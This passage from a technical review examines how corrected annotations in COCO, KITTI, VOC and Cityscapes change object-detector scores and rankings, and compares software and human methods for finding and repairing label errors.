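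The first three are open-vocabulary detectors, which Penquitt and colleagues used without further training. The last three had already been trained on COCO, and the researchers trained them again on the original labels of each of the other datasets. A change in an open-vocabulary detector's score should therefore reflect only the change in the test labels, whereas the last three can also lose the advantage of having learned the original labels' conventions.

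COCO is probably an exception, because Grounding DINO seems to have trained on it. Versions of Grounding DINO trained without COCO's labels have scored 48.4 and 52.5 on the dataset, and one whose training data included COCO scored 56.7, very close to the 56.9 here. If this version did train on COCO, the four detectors trained on COCO's labels lost 3.9 to 5.2 points, and the other two lost 0.7 and 0.1. OWL-ViT's score was low to begin with, so it had less to lose. But YOLO-World started only 2.6 points behind Faster R-CNN and lost 3.3 points less. Part of the fall on COCO therefore seems to come from detectors having learned the original labels' conventions, and not only from the test being harder.

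On VOC, the open-vocabulary detectors lost about as much as the others, so correcting the labels probably made the test itself harder. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the lower scores to lower recall on the more complete labels. Small objects can't fully explain the drop, since Grounding DINO also lost 4 points on large objects in VOC.

### The reversal on KITTI

KITTI's organisers withhold the labels of their test images, so Penquitt and colleagues divided the labelled images into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for validation. They trained RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN on the old labels of the training images. The images come from recorded drives, so unless the split kept whole drives together, a validation image may show the same street and even the same parked cars as a training image. Such overlap would have inflated the three detectors' scores on the old labels.

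The new labels include objects in KITTI's old "don't care" regions. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that Grounding DINO was already detecting these objects, while the trained detectors had learned to ignore them. Penquitt and colleagues similarly attribute Grounding DINO's gain to former false positives becoming true positives.

This can't be the whole story, as the scores by object size show:

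| Objects in KITTI | RT-DETR, old labels | RT-DETR, new labels | Grounding DINO, old labels | Grounding DINO, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 76.2 | 13.2 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| Medium | 79.6 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 43.5 |
| Large | 80.2 | 44.4 | 36.2 | 67.5 |

Few large objects were missing from the old labels. Penquitt and colleagues counted strictly and found 188 missing objects at least 40 pixels tall in the validation images, which had 8,008 old boxes. Yet when the labels were corrected, RT-DETR's score on large objects alone fell by 36 points and Grounding DINO's rose by 31.

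Two other changes probably contributed, the first being the placement of box edges. Grounding DINO's AP rose by 6.0 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but by 15.3 at 0.75, so the new boxes seem to lie much closer to its own. RT-DETR had learned to reproduce the old edges, which the new test penalises.

The rules for classes also changed. The new truck class includes buses, for instance, and the number of trucks in the validation images rose from 237 to 433, while the number of seated people rose from 40 to 229. They are still a tiny share of all the boxes, but overall AP gives each of the seven classes equal weight. So if a detector's AP for seated people alone fell from 80 to 10, its overall AP would fall by 10 points.

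The retraining experiment gives a rough way to separate learned habits from a harder test. The table compares what the three detectors lost on the new KITTI labels with what they regained after training on them:

| Detector | Lost when the test labels changed | Regained by retraining | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 51.2 | 34.1 | 67% |
| YOLOv8 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.6 | 28.6 | 74% |

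Roughly two thirds of the drop in scores therefore comes from patterns the detectors learned from the old labels. This estimate is crude, because the retrained detectors also learned the new annotators' habits, and the two experiments may have used slightly different rules for which objects count.

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the detectors overfitted to their training data and don't generalise well to the actual task. That is a little harsh, since a detector that ignores far-off cars learned to do so from KITTI's labels. But a developer who needs those cars found could not tell from an AP of 78.5 that the detector misses them.

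Grounding DINO's low score on the old labels does not show that it was bad at finding cars. KITTI's own scoring program ignores detections inside "don't care" regions, so it would not penalize a detector for finding real objects there. The 2026 comparison follows COCO's protocol instead, and Penquitt and colleagues mention keeping those regions only for a separate test of methods that search for label errors. Some of Grounding DINO's gain on the corrected labels may therefore come from removing a penalty that KITTI's official scoring never imposed.

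### Cityscapes and the doubtful objects

All six detectors scored higher on the new Cityscapes labels. The new labels do contain objects that the old ones missed, but they also leave out objects that annotators weren't sure about. The scores so far count only objects for which one class won at least 80% of the votes. Penquitt and colleagues also report scores for a looser rule, under which a simple majority is enough:

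| Cityscapes | Old labels | New labels, over 50% of votes | New labels, at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 34.2 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 24.1 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 11.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| RT-DETR | 38.2 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 38.1 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 35.9 | 37.9 | 41.0 |

RT-DETR gained 4.3 points, but 3.4 of them came from dropping the doubtful objects. YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN also lose most of their gains under the looser rule. Only Grounding DINO keeps most of its improvement.

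The stricter rule raised every detector's score on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.5 points on COCO and by up to 4.9 on KITTI. Objects that people can't agree on are often small, blurred or half hidden, and they are hard for detectors too. Removing them from the test makes recall look better for the same reason missing labels do. But if a detector correctly finds a van for which only 70% of annotators voted "van", the test has no label for it to match.

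Penquitt and colleagues propose a score that keeps such objects and uses the votes themselves. Their Average Similarity works like AP, but replaces precision with the average agreement between the detector's class probabilities p and the annotators' vote shares q:

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum over all classes of |p − q|)

Suppose 70% of annotators call an object a van and 30% call it a car, while the detector gives 90% to van and 10% to car. The two distributions differ by 0.2 for each class, so the similarity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The program compares an unmatched detection with a label that gives 100% to "background", so a low-confidence false detection lowers the score less than a high-confidence one.

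On COCO, Grounding DINO still has the highest Average Similarity, at 55.1, but YOLO-World (48.1) overtakes YOLOv8 (46.6). The measure depends heavily on how a detector represents uncertainty. Faster R-CNN scores 12.7 on Cityscapes, where its AP is 41.0. Most of the other detectors don't output a probability for "background", so the researchers had to construct one from the class scores. These differences make Average Similarity hard to use for ranking detectors of different designs.

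### Do the rankings hold?

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, and a count supports them. Comparing six detectors with one another on each of four datasets gives 60 pairs. Only nine pairs change order when the labels are corrected, and one more becomes a tie. But the scores in most pairs were never close. OWL-ViT comes last on every dataset with either set of labels, which accounts for 20 of the 60 pairs.

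Among detectors with similar scores, the order is much less secure:

- On COCO, RT-DETR led YOLOv8 by 0.7 points and then trailed it by 0.6. Faster R-CNN went from 2.6 points ahead of YOLO-World to 0.7 behind.
- On VOC, YOLO-World overtook RT-DETR.
- On Cityscapes, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to second, and YOLOv8 replaced RT-DETR at the top, where the two had been only 0.1 apart.
- On KITTI, Grounding DINO went from fourth place, 49 points behind the leader, to first.

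The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. The changes on KITTI are far too large for chance to explain. The KITTI changes matter most to someone choosing between an open-vocabulary detector and one trained on the dataset, because the old labels favour the trained detector.

The changes on COCO-ReM follow a clearer pattern. The fifty detectors belong to two families. Region-based models, such as Mask R-CNN and ViTDet, first predict a box and then fill in an outline inside it. Query-based models, such as Mask2Former and OneFormer, start from a set of learned vectors called queries and turn each one into an outline by repeatedly consulting the whole image. Singh and colleagues found that the second family gained more:

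| Detector | Family | Original labels | COCO-ReM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade ViTDet-L | Region | 50.0 | 55.4 | 5.4 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | Query | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 |
| Cascade ConvNeXt-B | Region | 45.4 | 49.2 | 3.8 |
| Mask2Former Swin-T | Query | 44.6 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | Region | 51.0 | 56.7 | 5.7 |
| OneFormer InternImage-H | Query | 52.0 | 59.7 | 7.7 |

In the first two pairs, the region-based model scores higher on the original labels and the query-based model scores higher on COCO-ReM. Of the 400 possible comparisons between a query-based and a region-based model in the published scores, 33 show this change in order and none show the opposite change.

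Singh and colleagues inspected the outlines and found Mask2Former's visibly sharper than ViTDet's, so they regard the new order as the right one. However, the Segment Anything Model drew most of the new outlines, so the test may favour detectors that draw edges in the same way. Singh and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people preferred that model's outlines to those of a ViTDet detector, even though ViTDet scored higher on COCO. That is some evidence that COCO's coarse outlines hid a difference that people can see.

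COCO-ReM's ranking does not show that query-based models place better boxes, so it is not a reason for a team that needs only boxes to switch to them.

### Average recall and the limit on detections

How far average recall fell on COCO depends partly on how many detections the test allows. Penquitt and colleagues emphasise AR with a limit of ten detections per image, but they also report it with a limit of 100:

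| COCO | AR, limit of 10 | AR, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 70.5 → 63.7 | 77.4 → 71.7 |
| YOLO-World | 58.5 → 56.6 | 62.9 → 62.3 |
| OWL-ViT | 44.3 → 43.4 | 48.5 → 47.8 |
| RT-DETR | 63.6 → 57.6 | 69.6 → 64.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.4 → 58.0 | 67.0 → 64.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 60.6 → 54.8 | 65.0 → 60.0 |

The lower limit makes the first column misleading, because recall must fall when a crowded image gains enough boxes, however good the detector is. Suppose a photograph of a bookshelf has ten labelled books, and a detector finds them all with its ten permitted boxes, for a recall of 100%. If new annotators box 40 books, even a perfect detector can match only ten of them, so its recall can't exceed 25%. With a limit of 100 boxes, it would still reach 100%.

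On COCO, the six detectors' scores fell by an average of 4.3 points with a limit of ten and 3.3 with a limit of 100, so the lower limit explains roughly a quarter of the drop. The rest is what one would expect if COCO's old labels had left out many of the objects that detectors also miss.

AR doesn't measure that effect cleanly, though, because it also depends on where annotators put the box edges. On KITTI, Grounding DINO's AR with a limit of 100 detections per image rose from 56.3 to 68.2, even though the new labels include many more distant objects, while RT-DETR's fell from 85.5 to 41.2. Recall at an IoU of 0.5 alone would better show how many objects each detector overlooks, but the published recall figures are averages over all ten IoU thresholds.

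## Finding and repairing bad labels

Software can find many bad labels by comparing labels with a detector's predictions, so people can check a list of suspected errors instead of searching every image again. On real errors, the best method tested so far is also the simplest, which is to review the detections that match no label, starting with the most confident. At its best setting, it still misses 38% to 56% of the errors, depending on the dataset. These methods cannot flag an object that both the annotators and the detector missed.

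### How software flags a suspect label

**Confidence ranking** needs only the labels and a detector's output. A program lists every detection without a matching label, from most to least confident, so an unlabelled car detected with 0.97 confidence appears near the top. This method can't find spurious labels, because the detector returns no detections there.

**Loss inspection** covers that case too. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, reuse the loss that a two-stage detector minimises during training:

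score = class loss + box loss (first stage) + class loss + box loss (second stage)

The program calculates this score for each box the detector proposes and each human-drawn box. A high score suggests a labeling error, and each kind of error raises different parts of the sum. A missing label raises the first stage's class loss, because the detector finds an object where the labels indicate background. A wrong class raises the second stage's class loss, a loose box raises the box losses, and a spurious label raises both class losses.

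**ObjectLab** scores whole images. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, split the images into five parts and use a detector trained on four of them to make predictions for the fifth. This keeps the detector from memorising the labels under review, though it can still learn the annotators' habits from the other images. Each image then gets three scores from 0 to 1, where low means suspect:

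- The "overlooked" score is low if a detection with a confidence above 0.95 has no label of the same class near it.
- The "badly located" score is low if a human box fits poorly with the nearest overlapping detection of its class.
- The "swapped" score is low if a human box closely matches a detection of another class with a confidence above 0.95.

An image can have many boxes, so the program combines their scores in an average that gives more weight to boxes with low scores. A box with score q gets a weight proportional to exp(1 − q). Two boxes with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so their weighted average is 0.35, compared with a plain average of 0.5. The image's final score is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

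**MetaDetect** trains a second model on the detector's output to predict whether a detection will match a label. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes how to find label errors with these predictions. A detection is suspect if the second model gave it a high chance of matching a label but no label matches it. However, the second model learns from the flawed labels. If annotators usually skip distant pedestrians, it will learn that detections of them rarely match a label and give them a low chance of matching, so the missing labels won't be flagged.

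Bad labels can also be found without a trained detector. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, cut out each boxed object and use a general image model to find the ten most similar cut-outs in the dataset. If an object labelled "cat" has seven dogs and three cats among its neighbours, the label is suspect. The method finds wrong classes but has trouble with misplaced boxes, and it misses objects that were never boxed because it can't cut them out. Missing those objects is a serious limitation, since the corrected version of PASCAL VOC 2012 that they used as a clean starting point fixes 3,215 overlooked objects and only 13 wrong classes.

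### Artificial errors and real ones

The specialised methods did well in their first tests. Schubert and colleagues added equal numbers of deleted boxes, shifted boxes, wrong classes and spurious labels to two carefully labelled datasets. Loss inspection found these errors better than every simpler method, including one based on detection confidence. They also reviewed 200 of the suspected errors it flagged in each of several real datasets. Up to 71.5% were real errors in the public datasets, as were 97% in a private dataset of car parts. Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed the 100 COCO training images that ObjectLab scored lowest and found errors in 71. When images were ranked by the detector's AP on each one instead, only 22 had errors.

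Reviews like these show how good the top of a list is, but not how many errors never reach it. Penquitt and colleagues could measure both in 2026, because their re-annotation of four datasets had already located tens of thousands of real errors. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if precision and recall both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of flagged boxes that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the method flags. The table gives each method's best F1, in percent:

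| Method | KITTI | COCO | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 59.3 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| ObjectLab | 36.9 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| MetaDetect | 24.3 | 31.1 | 36.1 | 28.1 |
| Loss inspection | 22.9 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| Every unmatched detection, unranked | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Reviewing every unmatched detection on COCO without ranking would find 98% of the roughly 24,200 known errors (last row). But reviewers would have to check about 1.1 million boxes in 5,000 images, and only one box in 48 would contain a real error. At its best setting, confidence ranking cuts the list to about 33,000 boxes and finds about 12,400 of the errors.

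The specialised methods probably did so much worse on real errors than on artificial ones partly because the mix of errors was different. In the artificial test, each of the four kinds made up a quarter of the errors. Of COCO's real errors in the 2026 benchmark, 67% are missing labels, 32% are loose boxes and 1% are wrong classes. The benchmark has no category for spurious labels, so finding them doesn't improve loss inspection's score.

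Real omissions are also harder to find than artificial ones. Deleting boxes at random removes many from large, clear objects, which a detector then finds with high confidence. Annotators mostly miss small or hidden objects, which the detector is also less sure about, and ObjectLab ignores any possible omission that the detector reports with a confidence of 0.95 or less. ObjectLab's first tests are consistent with this. With the same type of detector, 89 of its top 100 suspects were actually mislabeled on images with artificial errors, but only 49 were on COCO images with natural ones. Part of that gap arose because errors were more common in the first set, where they affected 22% of images, compared with 12% in the second.

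The comparison is not quite fair to loss inspection, which ran on Cascade R-CNN because it needs a two-stage detector, while the other methods used Grounding DINO. The choice of detector can change how the methods rank. In an earlier test on KITTI's pedestrians, MetaDetect did better than plain confidence with YOLOX but worse with Cascade R-CNN.

The absolute scores are all somewhat uncertain. Penquitt and colleagues used their new labels to pick each method's best threshold, which a team cleaning a new dataset can't do. On the other hand, the new labels still miss some objects, so a few of the flags counted as wrong are probably right.

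### Objects that neither people nor detectors find

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* measured how many pedestrian label errors detectors fail to find. In 1,497 KITTI images, careful re-annotation found 330 pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall that the original labels had missed or boxed badly. YOLOX located 186 of the 330 and Cascade R-CNN located 260, even when the researchers accepted their least confident detections. Ranking YOLOX's detections better could not have revealed the 44% of errors it missed. With smaller pedestrians included, up to 66% of the errors went unflagged.

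Grounding DINO's unmatched detections covered more than 99.9% of the known errors in KITTI, which seems far better. But an IoU of 0.1 was enough for a detection to count, and with so many boxes per image, some will match an error by chance. The known errors also leave out any object the re-annotators missed.

Estimates of label error rates that rest on flagged images can be far too low for the same reason. Tkachenko and colleagues looked through images at the top, middle and bottom of ObjectLab's ranking and estimated that 5% of COCO's images have an overlooked object, 3% a badly placed box and 0.7% a wrong class. Kim and colleagues had a human expert go through COCO's training images, and their figures imply that about 35% contain some labelling fault. The expert also counted group boxes as faults, so the definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

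### People check the flagged boxes

REC✓D, the repair method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, asks crowd workers two questions about each flagged box. The first is whether the object is a real human, which rules out statues and posters. The second is what the person is doing, because KITTI's pedestrian class covers people standing or walking, not cyclists. Eleven people answer each question, and the program scores the box by multiplying the two shares of answers that fit a pedestrian. If ten people see a real human and nine see someone standing or walking, the score is 10/11 × 9/11 ≈ 0.74.

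The researchers compared this with cheaper and more expensive checks:

| Check | Answers per box | Working time per box |
|---|---|---|
| One question: "Is it a pedestrian?" | 11 | 38 seconds |
| Two questions | 22 | 57 seconds |
| Two questions, with extra answers for disputed boxes | 33 on average | 78 seconds |
| Full procedure behind the reference labels | 48 on average | 125 seconds |

Annotators needed another 44 seconds to draw a box by hand, a step they could skip for flagged boxes. Most of the detector-based methods therefore found 150 to 200 errors in no more annotator time than the fastest fully human procedure took.

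But the cheapest check, a single question, introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality checking adds more mistakes than it removes. Chance explains much of this. Suppose 70% of all workers would call a blurry figure a pedestrian, and the rule is to accept a box only above 80%. The figure would wrongly pass 31% of the time with 11 answers and 9% of the time with 33.

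In REC✓D, people verify every addition, which protects against a detector's false alarms. The repaired dataset is still biased, because it gains only objects that a detector could find and because unsure workers tend to accept a suggested class, as they did with kitchen items in the 2026 re-annotation.

### Software relabels the dataset

In MJ-COCO (2025), no person checks the new boxes. Kim and colleagues first trained a program to recognise unusual patterns in the detector's loss on each image. It flagged about 41,000 of COCO's training images, 71% of which the human expert had judged faulty, and missed about 11,600 faulty images.

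The relabelling then had four steps:

1. Run a detector on six versions of the image, such as flipped and enlarged ones, and keep objects that it finds in at least four.
2. Merge boxes that overlap heavily.
3. Have a separate image classifier check the boxes with low confidence.
4. Adjust each box to the pixels that most influenced the classifier.

The number of boxes around people rose from 262,465 to 435,252, and the number around bananas from 9,458 to 49,705. With no human check, nobody knows how many of these are right. A comparison with the people who relabelled COCO's validation images in 2026 gives a rough idea of where the software differs:

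| Class | Growth in MJ-COCO (training images) | Growth in the 2026 re-annotation (validation images) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +66% | +51% |
| Chair | +47% | +61% |
| Book | +44% | +177% |
| Apple | +234% | +396% |
| Carrot | +96% | +450% |

The software added proportionally more labels for people than the human annotators did, but far fewer for books and carrots. Detectors have the most trouble with small objects in rows and heaps, so automatic relabelling seems to leave many of these objects unlabelled.

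Retraining gives an indirect test of the new labels. The table shows how AP changed when Kim and colleagues trained each detector on MJ-COCO instead of COCO:

| Detector | Tested on COCO | Tested on Sama-COCO | Tested on Objects365 | Tested on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| YOLOX | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | −0.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
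| Libra R-CNN | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The Sama-COCO column is the most useful, because professional annotators corrected those test labels by hand. All five detectors improved on these labels. AP rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points on small objects, and four of the five also gained 0.4 to 1.5 points on medium ones. Four of the five got worse on large objects. That pattern fits labels that fill in some missing objects but place edges less accurately than people do.

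Some automatic methods also delete labels. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* describes a loop for weed photographs that adds a box where a detection has a confidence above 0.9, moves human boxes that fit the prediction poorly, and can remove a human box where the detector finds nothing. With artificial errors in 10% of the boxes, the loop recognised 89% to 93% of the missing boxes. The deletion rule is risky on real data because it can't distinguish a spurious label from a correct box around a small, half-hidden weed that the detector missed. The loop can therefore erase the examples most needed to train the detector.

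### Models label, and a separate check looks for gaps

Meta built the training data for SAM 3, a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "striped cat", with a process that treats missing objects as a problem of their own. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe these steps:

1. One model suggests phrases for an image, and another outlines the objects that match each phrase.
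2. A first check accepts or rejects each outline.
3. A second check asks whether every matching object in the image has an outline.
4. If the answer is no, a person adds, removes or redraws outlines by hand.

The third step makes the same check as the old ImageNet loop. It searches the whole image without starting from a list of suspected errors, and REC✓D and MJ-COCO have no such search.

At first people did both checks. Carion and colleagues then trained language models that accept images on people's answers and used them for most of the checking, which roughly doubled the output and left people to work on the hardest cases. The high-quality part of the training set has 52 million outlines. A second, synthetic part has 1.4 billion outlines, all labelled without human involvement.

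The model that checks for missing objects is weaker than the one that judges outlines. The outline model worked on new kinds of images without further training, but the missing-object model first needed more human answers about images of that kind. It may also miss objects in crowded scenes if the people whose answers it learned from tended to answer "nothing missing" for them. The check covers only the suggested phrases, so it won't find missing lamps if no model suggests "lamp".

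Even so, the checks improve the labels. In one experiment, Carion and colleagues kept all food and drink images out of training and produced new labels for them in three ways. Training on SAM 3's raw output helped a little. With enough data, labels that had passed both automatic checks worked about as well as labels corrected by humans.

### When a model's relatives label the test

Model-made labels are a bigger problem in a test set, because they favour detectors that resemble the model. Suppose model A proposes boxes for 70 of the 100 objects in an image set, and annotators then add half of the other 30, which gives 85 reference labels. A later version of model A finds the same 70 objects, and all 70 count as correct. Model B also finds 70, but 20 of them are among the 30 that model A missed. Only about 10 of those 20 have labels, so only about 60 of model B's detections count as correct.

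| | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of model A | 70% | 70/85 = 82% |
| Model B | 70% | 60/85 = 71% |

The two are equally good, but the first scores almost 12 points higher. The same can happen with box edges if annotators leave a proposed box where it is.

SAM 3's benchmark avoids some of this. In its most careful part, three people annotated each pair of image and phrase, and a prediction is scored against whichever annotation it fits best. But for some of the older datasets in the benchmark, SAM 3's predecessor, SAM 2, drew the outlines from existing boxes. A high score on those datasets partly reflects how closely SAM 3's outlines match SAM 2's. In the 2026 re-annotation, by contrast, people placed the first points, so the labels weren't limited to objects a detector had found.

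### What a limited budget should buy

Expert checking helps most where the crowd and the software disagree. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, using microscope images of kidney tissue, in which doctors look for dark deposits that help diagnose disease. Five medical students drew boxes around the deposits. Pathologists then relabelled 200 images, and the researchers trained one detector on all the pathologists' labels and another on only the labels for deposits that the students had also found.

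Most of the 200 were images on which the students and the two detectors disagreed strongly. In the remaining images, software settled the simple cases, and pathologists reviewed only the disputed boxes. The table shows how Faster R-CNN did after training on each set of labels:

| Training labels | AP50 | Cost, relative to pathologists labelling everything |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.4 | 3.5% |
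| Students, with automatic correction | 56.2 | 3.5% |
| Pathologists relabel random images and check disputed boxes | 64.1 | 31.7% |
| Pathologists relabel selected images and check disputed boxes | 67.2 | 26.7% |
| Pathologists only | 70.1 | 100% |

Selective checking gained almost 19 points over the students' labels for about a quarter of the full cost. Spending the other three quarters would have gained only 3 more points. Choosing the images by disagreement also gave better results than choosing them at random, and cost less. The dataset is small and has a single class, and the costs are calculated as if a pathologist's work costs ten times a student's. The exact percentages therefore won't apply to street scenes.

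More annotators per image are worth paying for only where the labels are in doubt. In the Bengaluru traffic data, two volunteers were nearly always enough to settle a vehicle's class, and extra votes on clear cases did not help with vehicles that had no box. REC✓D shows that more votes do help on doubtful boxes close to the threshold. A team can therefore start with a few answers per box and buy more only when those answers conflict.

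Whether more images or better labels help more depends on the type of error. In a COCO experiment by Wang and colleagues, detectors trained on many images with rough boxes did better than those trained on fewer images with careful boxes. For missing boxes, evidence from ordinary photographs favours fewer images with complete labels, but aerial photographs gave the opposite result. No study has compared more images, more annotators and more checking on the same dataset with the same budget.

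### Training labels or test labels first?

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend repairing both training and test labels, since errors in test labels can lead a team to choose the wrong model. If the budget covers only one, the test labels should usually come first, because without repaired test labels the team can't tell whether repairing the training labels worked. For example, all five detectors scored lower on COCO's original test labels when trained on MJ-COCO's repaired labels than when trained on COCO's original ones.

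Test sets are also small enough for people to search thoroughly for bad labels. COCO has almost 24 times as many training images as validation images, so with the same total hours, people can spend far longer on each validation image.

Training labels and test labels need different repair methods. A biased repair to training labels can still help. If software adds labels only for the missed objects that a detector can find, the next detector gets more examples and treats fewer real objects as background. An independent test will show whether that improved it.

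In test labels, the same repair corrects precision but makes measured recall less accurate. In the earlier example with 100 objects, annotators boxed 78.5 and the detector found 72, of which 8.55 had no label. If a team checks all of the detector's unmatched boxes and adds those 8.55 objects to the test labels, measured precision rises from 77.4% to the true 87.8%. But the detector now finds 72 of 87.05 labelled objects, so measured recall rises from 80.8% to 82.7%, further from the true 72%. This happens because the team has added only objects that the detector had already found. To correct recall, people have to search the test images without starting from the detector's boxes.
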